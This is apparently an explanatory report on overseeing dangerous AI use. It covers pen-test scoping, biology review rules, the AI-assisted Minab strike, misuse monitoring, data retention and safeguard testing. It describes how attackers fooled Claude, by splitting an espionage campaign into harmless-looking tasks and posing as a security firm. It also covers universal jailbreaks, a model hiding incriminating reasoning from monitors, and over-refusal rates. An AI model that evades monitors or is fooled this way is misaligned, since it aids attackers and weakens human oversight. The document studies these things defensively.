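Before a penetration test, someone who controls the target normally signs a written authorisation. It sets the *scope*, meaning the systems the testers may attack, the dates, and the techniques they must avoid. It should also name a person at the client who can stop the test at any hour. The signed authorisation protects the testers from prosecution, and setting the scope makes the client think about what might break.

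Anthropic requires both government and in-house red teams to get approval before each test, but does not require that approval in writing. Spoken approval might therefore satisfy the rule, but nobody could later check what it covered.

Suppose the five-person testing firm has a contract to attack a medical clinic's booking site. During the test, Claude finds a password that also seems to open a server belonging to the clinic's billing supplier. The clinic can't give permission on the supplier's behalf, so the test leader should stop, tell the clinic, and wait until the supplier agrees. But an agent can find a password and try it within seconds, long before the leader reads the log, so most of the review has to happen before the test. The leader copies the approved addresses into a network filter, and then only has to decide on requests to change the list.

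The authorisation should also specify how flaws are handled. Usually the tester reproduces each one, reports it privately to the owner with an estimate of its severity, and tests again after the repair. If other organisations use the same software, the owner can't fix the problem alone. The tester then tells the software's maker privately and withholds the details from the public until a patch is out or an agreed period, often 90 days, has passed. Security researchers call this coordinated disclosure.

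Working exploits need stricter handling than reports, because they stay dangerous until everyone has installed the patch. A company can keep a register of exploits and of who has copies, and delete the exploits when the test ends. This would make the payroll tester's theft easier to notice, though a good tester could still rebuild the exploit from memory. The volume of reports is a newer problem. Mozilla fixed 271 AI-found bugs in a single Firefox release, and a small client could not check reports nearly that fast.

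### How institutions review dangerous biology

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research, issued its first guidelines for work with recombinant DNA nearly 50 years ago, according to its *Request for Comment* (2026). Biosafety committees at the institutions it funds apply these guidelines and mostly consider accidents, such as a virus escaping from the laboratory. A separate kind of review covers the risk of deliberate misuse.

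The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) now governs this second kind of review in the United States. It replaced a 2024 policy on dual-use research and enhanced pathogens. It bars federal funding for *dangerous gain-of-function research*, defined as work that seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more transmissible or helping it resist treatment, and that could seriously harm society, for example through an uncontrolled outbreak.

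Research that could potentially lead to one of these outcomes can still receive federal money, but only after review:

1. The lead researcher decides whether the proposal meets either definition and attests to the answer in writing.
2. If it might, the researcher and an institutional review entity weigh the risks and benefits. The entity needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest.
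3. If a federal agency is considering the proposal for funding, they write a fuller assessment and a plan of safeguards. The plan has to keep the project from becoming dangerous gain-of-function research. It can't be a plan for doing such research more safely.
4. A single national review body makes a recommendation to the agency, within 90 days where practicable.
5. The institution checks funded projects at least once a year. If a project may have crossed the line, the researcher must halt it immediately and notify the institution and the agency within 24 hours.

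The first step relies on the person who wants the grant. Funding agencies are supposed to look for projects that researchers have wrongly cleared, and the national body may audit up to 25% of the negative answers each year. Even at 25%, a random audit would miss about three-quarters of the wrong answers. The threat of losing federal life-science funding for up to five years should make researchers more careful, but it is poor at preventing honest mistakes.

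Honest mistakes seem likely because the definitions leave a lot to judgement. A project has "potential" if experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear the vague wording will complicate the rules.

The system was still incomplete in late 2026. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their review entities. The policy's deadlines were 18 October for the national body and 17 November for agencies' guidance to institutions, although another passage gives agencies 180 days for their own implementation guidance. Meanwhile, an earlier suspension applies. In July, NIH told researchers in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that projects already flagged as potentially dangerous would stay paused until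 NIH had set its own requirements. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed the pause in early September.

### Designs that exist only on a computer

Suppose a researcher asks an AI model to redesign a viral surface protein so that antibodies no longer recognise it. If the researcher also proposes to put the protein into a live virus, the policy applies and may well rule out federal funding. It does not prohibit the design work alone unless that work involves a country, institution or person that the government considers "of concern". Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the government did not ban the use of AI in hazardous biology and will instead convene a group of agencies to follow developments.

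There are good reasons for this exemption. A design can't infect anyone by itself, many designs won't work, and vaccine developers need to predict the same changes that an attacker would want. A five-member committee also couldn't review every computer run. But a file is much easier to copy than a virus, so other people may already have the design by the time a laboratory applies to build it. A privately funded group would not have to apply at all, because the policy only encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt equivalent checks.

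NIH's draft biosafety policy has a similar limit. It would widen the biosafety committees' job from engineered DNA to biohazards in general, including natural disease agents and toxins. But NIH (2026) says in its summary of the changes that the draft covers only research "in laboratory settings". The public could comment on it until 19 October.

The July policy suits AI better than its predecessors in one respect, because it replaces lists of agents with a definition based on risk. A pathogen newly invented by a model would not be on any list, but the new definition would cover it as soon as somebody proposed to make it.

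Companies that synthesise DNA to order can also review a sequence after it is designed and before anyone has the material. A new sequence may not resemble any known pathogen, which makes it hard to screen. Yassif describes a metadata standard, developed at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, to help these companies understand the intended function of sequences that AI tools generate. A reviewer could then check the order against that description, provided that the customer couldn't attach a false one.

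### The strike on Minab

Biology reviewers can take weeks over one proposal, but military reviewers may have to judge many targets in a day, and a mistake can kill people within an hour.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an air strike hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, Newsweek, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. A UN mission counted 157 dead and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026).

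US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the war's first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System. Maven, a command and intelligence platform from the software company Palantir, uses AI to combine intelligence and recommend targets, which people then review.

O'Connor writes that media reports, citing US officials, confirm American involvement in the Minab school strike and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, writes that the site had changed but the military had not updated its record of it. EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, reports that Maven recommended the school site as a target. Shrivastav's *Minab School Strike*, also drawing on Bloomberg, describes a rushed targeting process and deep cuts to the teams that work to protect civilians.

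Even if Maven did recommend the school, its software may have worked as intended but relied on an outdated record. Former officials told O'Connor that AI-supported systems in the war largely performed as programmed, and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. It would help to know whether Maven showed its users how old the record was.

The Pentagon's investigation might answer that. It began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which also relays a CNN report that the military delayed a related intelligence review. Members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November. Outlook India's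 *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that the investigation found that outdated intelligence and AI-assisted targeting contributed to the strike, but outsiders can't check what the investigators concluded or how much weight they gave to AI.

Even less is known about Claude, which Maven reportedly ran at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and that he said a human makes the final decision. Claude could have summarised a document about the site, helped to rank it, or had nothing to do with it, and each possibility would call for a different remedy. Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk’s Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes* describes a later government legal brief on the use of Grok, another company's model, in Maven against Iran, but this does not show which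 models Maven ran on 28 February.

David Petraeus, a retired US general, also believes that a human made the final decision. Even so, that person may not have had the time and evidence needed to refuse. Similar mistakes have happened without AI. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. O'Connor notes that investigations blamed human error by overwhelmed personnel. AI may have made the error at Minab more likely or harder to notice, but the public evidence doesn't establish that it caused the strike.

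### A thousand recommendations in a day

Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review targets. If 1,000 recommendations arrived evenly over 24 hours and people had to check all of them, one reviewer on duty at all times would have 1.44 minutes for each. With ten reviewers on duty at all times, each recommendation could get 14.4 minutes.

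| Reviewers on duty at all times | Minutes per recommendation | Minutes each if two people check every one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 14.4 | 7.2 |
| 20 | 28.8 | 14.4 |

With eight-hour shifts, keeping ten reviewers on duty around the clock takes 30 people, without counting cover for breaks. If half of the recommendations came in the first four hours, the ten on duty would have under five minutes to review each one.

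This is an illustration, not a reconstruction of the first day in Iran. The 1,000 is the number of targets struck, and planners may have reviewed many of them weeks earlier. The number of reviewers is invented. Forces had struck 13,000 targets by the one-month mark, an average of about 430 a day. At that pace, ten reviewers would have had more than half an hour for each target.

Sorting the cases could save time. Eight people on duty could manage if they spent five minutes on every recommendation and another hour on the 100 most doubtful, but they would have to know which 100 to pick. An outdated record can look as certain as a current one, so a system that sorted targets by its own confidence might give a case like Minab only a five-minute review. Sorting by the age of the evidence, or by how close a target is to homes and schools, would be safer.

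### When the advice is wrong

People with enough time may still follow bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues randomly divided 44 AI-trained doctors in Pakistan into two groups. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. One group got sound advice on all six, while the other got advice containing deliberate errors on three. The first group scored about 85% and the second about 73%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the errors did not affect scores on the other three cases, they lowered scores on the affected cases by about twice that much.

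Experienced reviewers are less likely to be misled by wrong AI suggestions, but their accuracy still drops substantially. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 breast scans alongside ratings presented as coming from an AI system. Twelve of the ratings were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggested rating was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82% to about 46%.

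*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Holbrook and colleagues, tested people on a task closer to targeting. Across two experiments, 558 people saw a rapid series of images, each marked as an enemy or a civilian, and then had to classify one from memory. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and they could change their answer. When it disagreed, they did so roughly three-fifths of the time in the first experiment and two-thirds of the time in the second. Because the robot's responses were random, these reversals lowered their accuracy towards chance.

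None of the participants were officers choosing real targets, and the researchers planted errors far more often than a useful system would make them. But rarer errors could make reviewers more trusting. In Anthropic's study of approval prompts, each tester saw only one dangerous command, and most testers approved it.

Holbrook's participants recorded their own judgement before they saw the machine's, as is often suggested for reviewers, and still deferred to it. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation, but the experiments suggest that people can't reliably tell from the recommendation itself. They need something else to compare it with, such as a recent photograph of the site.

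A second reviewer helps more when the two reviewers' mistakes are independent. Suppose each reviewer misses one error in five. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only about one in 25. But if both read the same outdated file, the second may catch nothing that the first missed. In a security test, the scope document gives the reviewer separate evidence because it comes from the owner, not the agent. The national biology body can draw on intelligence and law enforcement agencies for facts that a researcher may not have.

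### The power and the incentive to refuse

A reviewer who spots an error also needs the power to stop the act. If officials did ignore warnings about Minab, somebody may have noticed the problem but lacked the authority to hold the strike, or the warning may never have reached the person who had it. A workable rule would let any reviewer put a target on hold and require a named commander to give a reason for lifting the hold. The biology policy similarly requires researchers to halt suspect work without waiting for a committee, but its national body can only make recommendations, and the funding agency decides.

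Records make it possible to find out later which of these things went wrong. For each target, a useful record would include the recommendation, the sources and their dates, the models that processed them, any warnings, and the time the reviewer spent. With such records, the military could presumably answer the question from Anthropic's chief executive about Claude, if it chose to. Parts of the records would have to stay secret, but Congress can examine those in closed hearings. The biology policy takes a middle course between secrecy and disclosure. Institutions keep records that show their compliance, and the national body publishes a yearly account of its recommendations without sensitive details.

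Reviewers' incentives are harder to fix. Feldstein argues that commanders use targeting systems mainly to generate as many targets as possible, and that leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. An officer whose unit is judged on its strike count has a reason not to spend an hour checking one doubtful target. In a security firm, the person who reviews an agent's work may also have promised the client a report by Friday. The biology policy excludes committee members with a conflict of interest, but every member may still work for the institution that wants the grant.

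Heads of research agencies may ask the national body for a fast review of a biology project, within 30 days, in a public emergency or when the work is critical to national security. They may ask only if the project's potential benefits exceed its potential risks. This condition is a weakness because the review itself is largely supposed to determine whether that is true, and the agency may already want the project to go ahead.

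Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. Lewis thinks checking the result afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine makes the decision. Without that check, a military can't tell whether its tools are making such errors more or less common. Lewis also says that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them. Suppliers may now be offering some without being asked. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes the company's new emphasis on protecting civilians. Such features will do little good if commanders still reward the reviewers who approve targets fastest.

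## Monitoring use and responding to misuse

A customer's own reviewers can miss a theft like the payroll tester's, and people who use a model alone have no reviewer. The developer can see the requests in both cases, but it receives far too many for its staff to read. Software therefore has to pick out the few that deserve attention, and people then decide what to do about the most serious ones.

### From a request to a ban

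If a user with no special access asks GPT-5.6 Sol to find flaws in a live website and chain them into a working attack, Sol's training should lead it to refuse. If it starts to answer anyway, the answer must still pass several automatic checks, described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

A fast classifier scans every conversation to determine whether it concerns cybersecurity or biological and chemical risks. If it does, a slower model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, determines which kind of threat the answer belongs to, if any, and blocks the answer if the risk is high. Running the slower model on unrelated conversations, such as requests for recipes or cover letters, would take a lot of computing power and detect very few threats.

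Another check runs while Sol is writing. A classifier can learn which patterns in a model's internal calculations, called activations, tend to come before harmful content. When it detects one, the system pauses the answer on the user's screen, runs a separate check on it, and then continues or stops it. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* points out that engineers doing legitimate work, such as checking code for vulnerabilities, may now face delays, refusals and even account reviews.

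OpenAI reviews an account that reaches a set level of risk, for example because the user keeps trying to chain exploits. Software examines the account's activity in more depth, and sometimes a person does too. OpenAI can then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, invite the user to apply for trusted access, remove its access to the most advanced cyber or biology abilities, or suspend or ban it.

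One account can serve many people. If a company builds a study app on GPT-5.6 and one of its 50,000 users asks for exploits, banning the company would cut off all the others. OpenAI therefore lets such companies attach an identifier to each end user's requests, so that it can act against that user alone.

Anthropic also uses both immediate and later checks for its most capable models, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Under its rules for these models, *Covered Models*, real-time classifiers cover all traffic and automated systems assess stored conversations. According to *Behold Mythos!*, the original Fable 5's classifiers flagged cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, building cutting-edge AI, and distillation (training another model on Claude's answers).

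Human investigators take over in the most serious cases. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, their leads come from detection tools, enforcement staff, outside intelligence partners and public sources. An outside lead can expose an account that every classifier missed. The investigators work out what the user was doing and, if the evidence allows, who the user is. Anthropic then bans the accounts and uses what it learned to improve its safeguards.

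### What a single request hides

A single request for a list of servers that run outdated software is too little evidence of malice to justify closing the sender's account. If one account in 10,000 is malicious, and malicious users are three times as likely as others to make this request, the chance that the sender is malicious rises only to about 3 in 10,000.

Ten different requests of this kind are much stronger evidence, even if none looks alarming on its own. If a malicious user is three times as likely as an innocent one to make each request, and the requests are otherwise unrelated, the odds that the account is malicious rise by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. The account is then about six times as likely to be malicious as innocent.

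But the requests are related. A penetration tester makes all ten in an ordinary week, so the pattern separates attackers from the general public much better than it separates them from testers. To tell attackers from testers, a reviewer needs other facts. A tester's requests might all concern one client that has signed an authorisation, while an attacker's might concern thirty unrelated organisations.

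Some attacks are visible only when monitoring covers more than one session. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one AI agent gave attack tasks to others and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next. A check on any one session would have covered only part of the operation. Monitoring across sessions also helps to detect stolen accounts, because a thief's activity may look nothing like the customer's usual work.

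The same monitoring can catch agents that go beyond what an honest user wanted. OpenAI checks for this on every request in which GPT-6 Astra uses tools, which takes significant computing power. Such monitors work best when they can read the model's written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute found that monitors limited to Sol's actions were much less reliable. Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating details in its reasoning, so written reasoning may be becoming less useful as evidence.

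### Catching a user once

In 2024, some AI safety researchers argued that developers could prevent catastrophic misuse even if people could often fool their models and filters. They assumed that an amateur trying to build a biological weapon would need the equivalent of many hours of expert advice, and so would have to ask at least hundreds of questions. The developer would only have to catch one of these questions, as long as it knew who the user was and could ban them and call the police.

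The proposal starts by removing dangerous biology from the training data of the general model. Biologists who pass an identity check could use a separate version that still has this knowledge. Several automatic monitors would score each question, and people would read the most suspicious 0.1%. If this catches a malicious question only 5% of the time, the chance of catching a user at least once over 100 such questions is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%.

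OpenAI now reasons similarly about biology. It is less worried about one answer slipping past one safeguard, because it thinks an attacker would need repeated help with problems at many steps, and frequent refusals or bans would hinder them. In cybersecurity, it concentrates on universal jailbreaks, because an attack can take hundreds of exchanges and an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each one would make slow progress.

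The 99.4% detection rate depends on how many questions the attacker needs to ask. If five good answers are enough, the same monitor detects the attacker only 23% of the time. Five answers are more likely to be enough as models improve, because a model that outperforms human experts might do most of the design work in response to a single request.

The calculation also assumes that every question brings a new chance of detection. But a method that evades the monitors once may evade them every time, so asking more questions may not increase the attacker's risk. This is a realistic concern because the AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its tests on GPT-5.6, though its testers had information that real attackers lack.

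Even if 99.4% of attackers were stopped, about one in 200 would get through. Under the proposal, if the police had more than three open investigations into people using the service to build biological weapons, the developer would have to close it or spend much more on review.

Monitors also flag honest users. If a monitor flags 0.1% of questions as suspicious and the flags fall at random, a virologist who asks 1,000 questions has about a 63% chance of being flagged at least once. A single flag therefore has to lead to a human reading the question, not to an automatic ban. A developer that bans users too readily will also lose biologists to competitors with looser rules.

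Under the 2024 argument, a developer could miss many more criminal requests in cybersecurity, because thousands of people already hack for a living and AI was expected to do harm mainly by making their work cheaper. The rough estimate was that a developer might keep the damage below $100 million by keeping criminal requests below 100,000. That estimate is now out of date. An agent can carry out most of an intrusion in one session, so far fewer missed requests can do serious damage.

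Identity checks and bans still seem worth having. They work best against people who fear arrest and need a lot of help, and are weaker against a foreign intelligence service, which can supply new identities.

### 99 attackers among 10,000 alerts

As with vetting, even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 accounts, 100 of them malicious, and its first check flags 99% of the malicious accounts and 1% of the others. It flags 99 attackers and 9,999 innocent users. If the developer banned every flagged account, it would ban 101 innocent users for each attacker.

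If a second check catches 95% of the remaining attackers and again wrongly flags 1% of the innocent users, the list shrinks to about 94 attackers and 100 innocent users. The last row of the table adds a human reviewer who judges both groups correctly 95% of the time.

| After this stage | Malicious accounts still flagged | Innocent accounts still flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
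| First check | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Second check | 94 | 100 | 48% |
| Human review | 89 | 5 | 95% |

The second check makes human review feasible. At half an hour per account, people would need about 5,000 hours to review every account the first check flagged, but only 97 hours to review those still flagged after the second.

As with human reviewers, two checks help most when they make different mistakes. A penetration tester flagged by the first check will probably also be flagged by a second one that reads the same messages. If the second check wrongly flagged 20% of the innocent users on the first list, about 2,000 of them would still be flagged, and fewer than 5% of the flags would be correct.

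Rarer misuse makes the problem worse. If 10 of the million accounts were malicious instead of 100, the original two checks would leave about 9 attackers and the same 100 innocent users flagged. Biology may be closer to this case, since very few people want to build a weapon and many have good reasons to ask about viruses.

### What developers have caught

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity that turned out to be a spying campaign, which it attributes with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes attempts to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few attempts succeeded. The group divided the attack into tasks that looked innocent, told Claude that it worked for a security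 firm, and used Claude Code for 80 to 90% of the work. At the campaign's peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second.

Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations where appropriate and worked with the authorities. Closing an account immediately limits the damage but may alert the rest of the group, so banning accounts one by one during the investigation was a reasonable compromise. By then, though, the group had extracted a large amount of private data.

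Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse describes a suspected Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic found that the attackers had copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stolen the complete development software for a drone's vision system. They also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Anthropic disrupted the activity only after these thefts.

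The same report covers several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, the data-theft group. They stole one target's AI API keys, and an attacker used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Weekly key replacement, which Anthropic now requires of verified security users who still have keys, would have cut that to a week at most. The attackers also stole more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records.

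These attacks moved much faster than an investigation can. In one case, the attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Banning attackers after days of human investigation protects later victims, but the first victims need real-time blocking or good defences of their own.

Only one case of misuse in the September report, a case of distillation, involved Fable or Mythos models. That is mildly encouraging, but the report goes back to December 2025, and Fable came out only in June.

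OpenAI publishes similar reports. Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* mentions an organised crime network, reportedly based in Cambodia, that tried to use AI to run its operations more smoothly. OpenAI also flagged accounts linked to the Chinese government that asked for proposals for large systems to monitor social media. Banning users while they are still asking for proposals may prevent more harm than banning them after a data theft, although they can take the same request elsewhere.

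Published cases cover only some of the misuse that occurs. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing accounts for which it had enough detail about what the attackers did. The number therefore doesn't measure how much misuse there was, and it excludes anyone Anthropic failed to catch.

### How long to keep the evidence

Comparing today's request with last week's requires a record of last week's. Keeping such records, known as *data retention*, is the most disputed part of monitoring.

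Anthropic already stored conversations on its consumer plans, but some business customers had *zero data retention*, an agreement that the developer would not store their requests or the model's answers after processing them. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic ended this option for its most capable models. It now keeps those models' inputs and outputs for at least 30 days by default and then deletes them, unless it is investigating a safety problem or the law requires it to keep them.

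A thirty-day retention period would cover the three weeks in which the attacker used the stolen key and a ten-day investigation. Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years under its general policy, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. Company-approved reviewers can read this content, and the system logs their access.

Under zero retention, real-time classifiers still check each request, and Anthropic keeps their results but not the text. It could therefore see that an account had triggered 40 cyber flags in a week, but not what the user had asked or whether the flags were right. It would also have no record of requests that looked harmless one at a time but were harmful together.

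After customers objected, Anthropic let eligible companies use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal work until a replacement was ready. Anthropic normally requires retention from everyone in its Cyber Verification Program, but a company that is exempt for Fable or Mythos can use all of the programme's models internally with zero retention. A company could therefore have Red Team Access, with few automatic blocks, and leave no stored conversations for Anthropic to review. These companies have passed strict vetting and the arrangement is meant to be temporary, but Anthropic would find it unusually hard to catch a dishonest employee at one of them.

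### Letting the customer hold the data

The replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, entered public beta in November 2026. The customer stores its requests and Claude's answers in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software (on some services, the cloud provider's) scans a rolling window of this data for signs of serious misuse or stolen passwords. It alerts the customer's security team without including any of the conversation. Pogorelec reports that neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can read the conversations.

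OpenAI continued to offer zero data retention and previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in August. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the content stays either on the customer's systems or on OpenAI's, encrypted so that only the customer's keys can unlock it. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI learns only its category and severity.

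| Arrangement | Who stores the conversations | Can software compare requests over time? | Who can read a flagged conversation? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's 30-day retention | Anthropic or its cloud partner | Yes | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Zero retention alone | Nobody, unless the customer keeps a copy | Not the text | The customer, if it kept a copy |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer | Yes | The customer's staff |
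| Private Safety Processing | The customer, or OpenAI under the customer's keys | Yes | The customer's staff |

Customer-held storage works well against a thief who steals the customer's key, because the customer wants to stop the thief as much as the developer does. It is less reliable when the person misusing the system works for the customer. At the five-person testing firm, the person who reads the alerts might be the one who triggered them. If the whole company is a front for criminals, it will ignore them. OpenAI's design handles this case somewhat better on paper, because OpenAI can take enforcement action based on the category and severity alone. Anthropic's real-time classifiers and enforcement systems would still apply, but its published design sends alerts about longer patterns to the customer.

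Studying conversations in groups also limits what staff see. In Clio, a system Anthropic described in 2024, a model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group without identifying details. Without reading anyone's messages, an analyst might learn that many accounts are producing nearly identical spam. This helps analysts discover kinds of misuse that no classifier yet covers. However, groups have to be fairly large to protect privacy, so analysts could easily miss a lone attacker with an unusual project.

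### The privacy dispute

Anthropic argues for data retention on the grounds that serious misuse can stretch across sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each request and immediately discards it will miss the pattern. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that stolen business accounts are hard to detect without a record of normal activity. The company also says it has never trained models on business data without explicit permission.

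Many customers accepted the security argument but still could not use the models. The law limits who may see the records of banks, hospitals and law firms, and a promise not to train on the data doesn't remove those limits. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on private puzzles, declined to run its verified tests of Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed the questions.

Hackers can also steal stored data, and courts can demand it. In the *New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said that zero-retention customers were unaffected because it had never had their data. Neither developer has explained whether a court could obtain logs in a customer's own storage through a case against the developer.

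Critics also object that the developer decides what counts as unsafe. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that neither company had published its exact criteria or an independent audit when the two new systems were announced. It adds that software has to unlock a conversation to scan it. A promise that no employee can read the text is therefore weaker than a promise that the developer has no means of access, and outsiders can't check either promise without technical details.

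The evidence for comparing requests over time is strong, since the 2025 espionage campaign relied on tasks that each looked innocent on their own. The case for letting the developer's staff read a bank's conversations is weaker, because the bank has trained people who can review them. An independent audit of the scanning software would settle more of this dispute than further promises from either company.

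Most people can't choose zero data retention. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that OpenAI's system is for eligible business and API customers and doesn't change ordinary ChatGPT plans, which never had zero retention. Someone who asks ChatGPT about an illness on a personal account therefore has less privacy protection than an eligible business customer.

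### When the ban is a mistake

In the worked example, the developer still bans 5 innocent users after two automatic checks and a human review. OpenAI accepts that account-level enforcement is "a coarse tool" in a field where honest and malicious work look alike, and that its systems may flag valuable defensive work.

Such mistakes do less harm when the response is milder. A user whom Sol's safeguards have blocked in ChatGPT or Codex can retry the request on a less capable model, and a defender can apply for trusted access to avoid some future blocks. Biologists without an institutional account, like the virologist in Taiwan, still can't apply for trusted access.

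Both companies let users contest a ban. An honest user needs to know roughly what they are accused of, but if the developer explains exactly which pattern triggered the ban, attackers learn what to change. The developer could instead give the type of activity and the date, such as "suspected attack on another company's server, 3 March". A penetration tester could then respond with the client's signed authorisation for that day.

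Retention also affects appeals. A customer with zero retention may have the only copy of the conversation. Under Private Safety Processing, the customer can investigate the alert in its own records and then decide whether to show OpenAI the relevant parts, so it may have to give up some of the privacy that zero retention provides to show that it did nothing wrong. With ordinary retention, the developer has the evidence, but perhaps not all of it. If Anthropic keeps a flagged exchange for two years and deletes the rest after 30 days, the harmless work around the exchange may be gone by the time someone appeals in the third month.

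Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a verified security user's access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Fast appeals matter most to people who depend on the model for their living. A small testing firm that loses access on Monday may miss a client's deadline on Friday. Anthropic publishes target times for reviewing applications, and a similar target for appeals would help such firms plan.

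Reviewers can't be too lenient with appeals, because malicious users will file them too. If all 94 banned users in the example appealed, and the reviewer wrongly reinstated 5% of the 89 malicious ones, four or five attackers would return, about as many as the innocent users the process is meant to reinstate. A different reviewer should therefore handle the appeal and ask for evidence that the first reviewer lacked.

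## Testing safeguards before release

The error rates in the vetting and monitoring examples were guesses. A developer needs to measure the actual rates before releasing a model and exposing its safeguards to real attackers.

### Five steps

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, sets out a procedure for testing safeguards in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. The full paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, comes with a template of questions for developers to answer. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra covers many of the same topics, so it can illustrate the steps.

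1. *State safeguard requirements.* The developer turns its rules for users into requirements for the safeguards. A rule that users may not carry out cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards stop them from doing so. The developer should also name the attackers it has in mind and state its assumptions. For Astra, OpenAI required safeguards that prevent malicious users from building exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, or from attacking hardened targets from start to finish.
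2. *Establish a safeguards plan.* The developer lists what it will use. System safeguards stop people who have access from getting harmful output, access safeguards keep attackers out, and maintenance safeguards keep the rest working as attackers adapt. OpenAI's plan for Astra had some of each, including refusals and monitors, vetting and bans, and a round-the-clock response to new jailbreaks.
3. *Document evidence of sufficiency.* Testers attack the safeguards, together or one at a time. They can also run fixed sets of prompts or have other AI systems search for weaknesses. AISI wants outsiders either to gather some of this evidence or to assess what the developer has gathered.
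4. *Establish a plan for regular assessment.* People keep inventing jailbreaks after a release, so the developer has to keep testing. OpenAI reruns old jailbreaks against new models and continues its red teaming after launch.
5. *Decide whether the evidence and assessment plan are sufficient.* The developer writes down why the safeguards meet the requirements and will go on meeting them. AISI sees value in showing this to outside critics and publishing a redacted version. At OpenAI, an internal report informed the recommendation of a Safety Advisory Group and then the leadership's decision. The public card summarises that report.

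The procedure doesn't cover theft of the model, and it lets the developer decide what counts as passing. OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it gave no number for what would be sufficient.

### What testers measure

Under-refusal and over-refusal are the easiest things to measure. Testers count how many harmful prompts a model answers and how many harmless ones it refuses. In OpenAI's biology tests, GPT-5.6 Sol responded unsafely to 5.7% of the most severe prompts, and its successor, Astra, to 0.2%. Needless refusals of harmless prompts doubled, from 1.1% to 2.2%. If real questions resembled the harmless test prompts, a biologist who asked 50 a day would get about one needless refusal a day from Astra, compared with one every two days from Sol.

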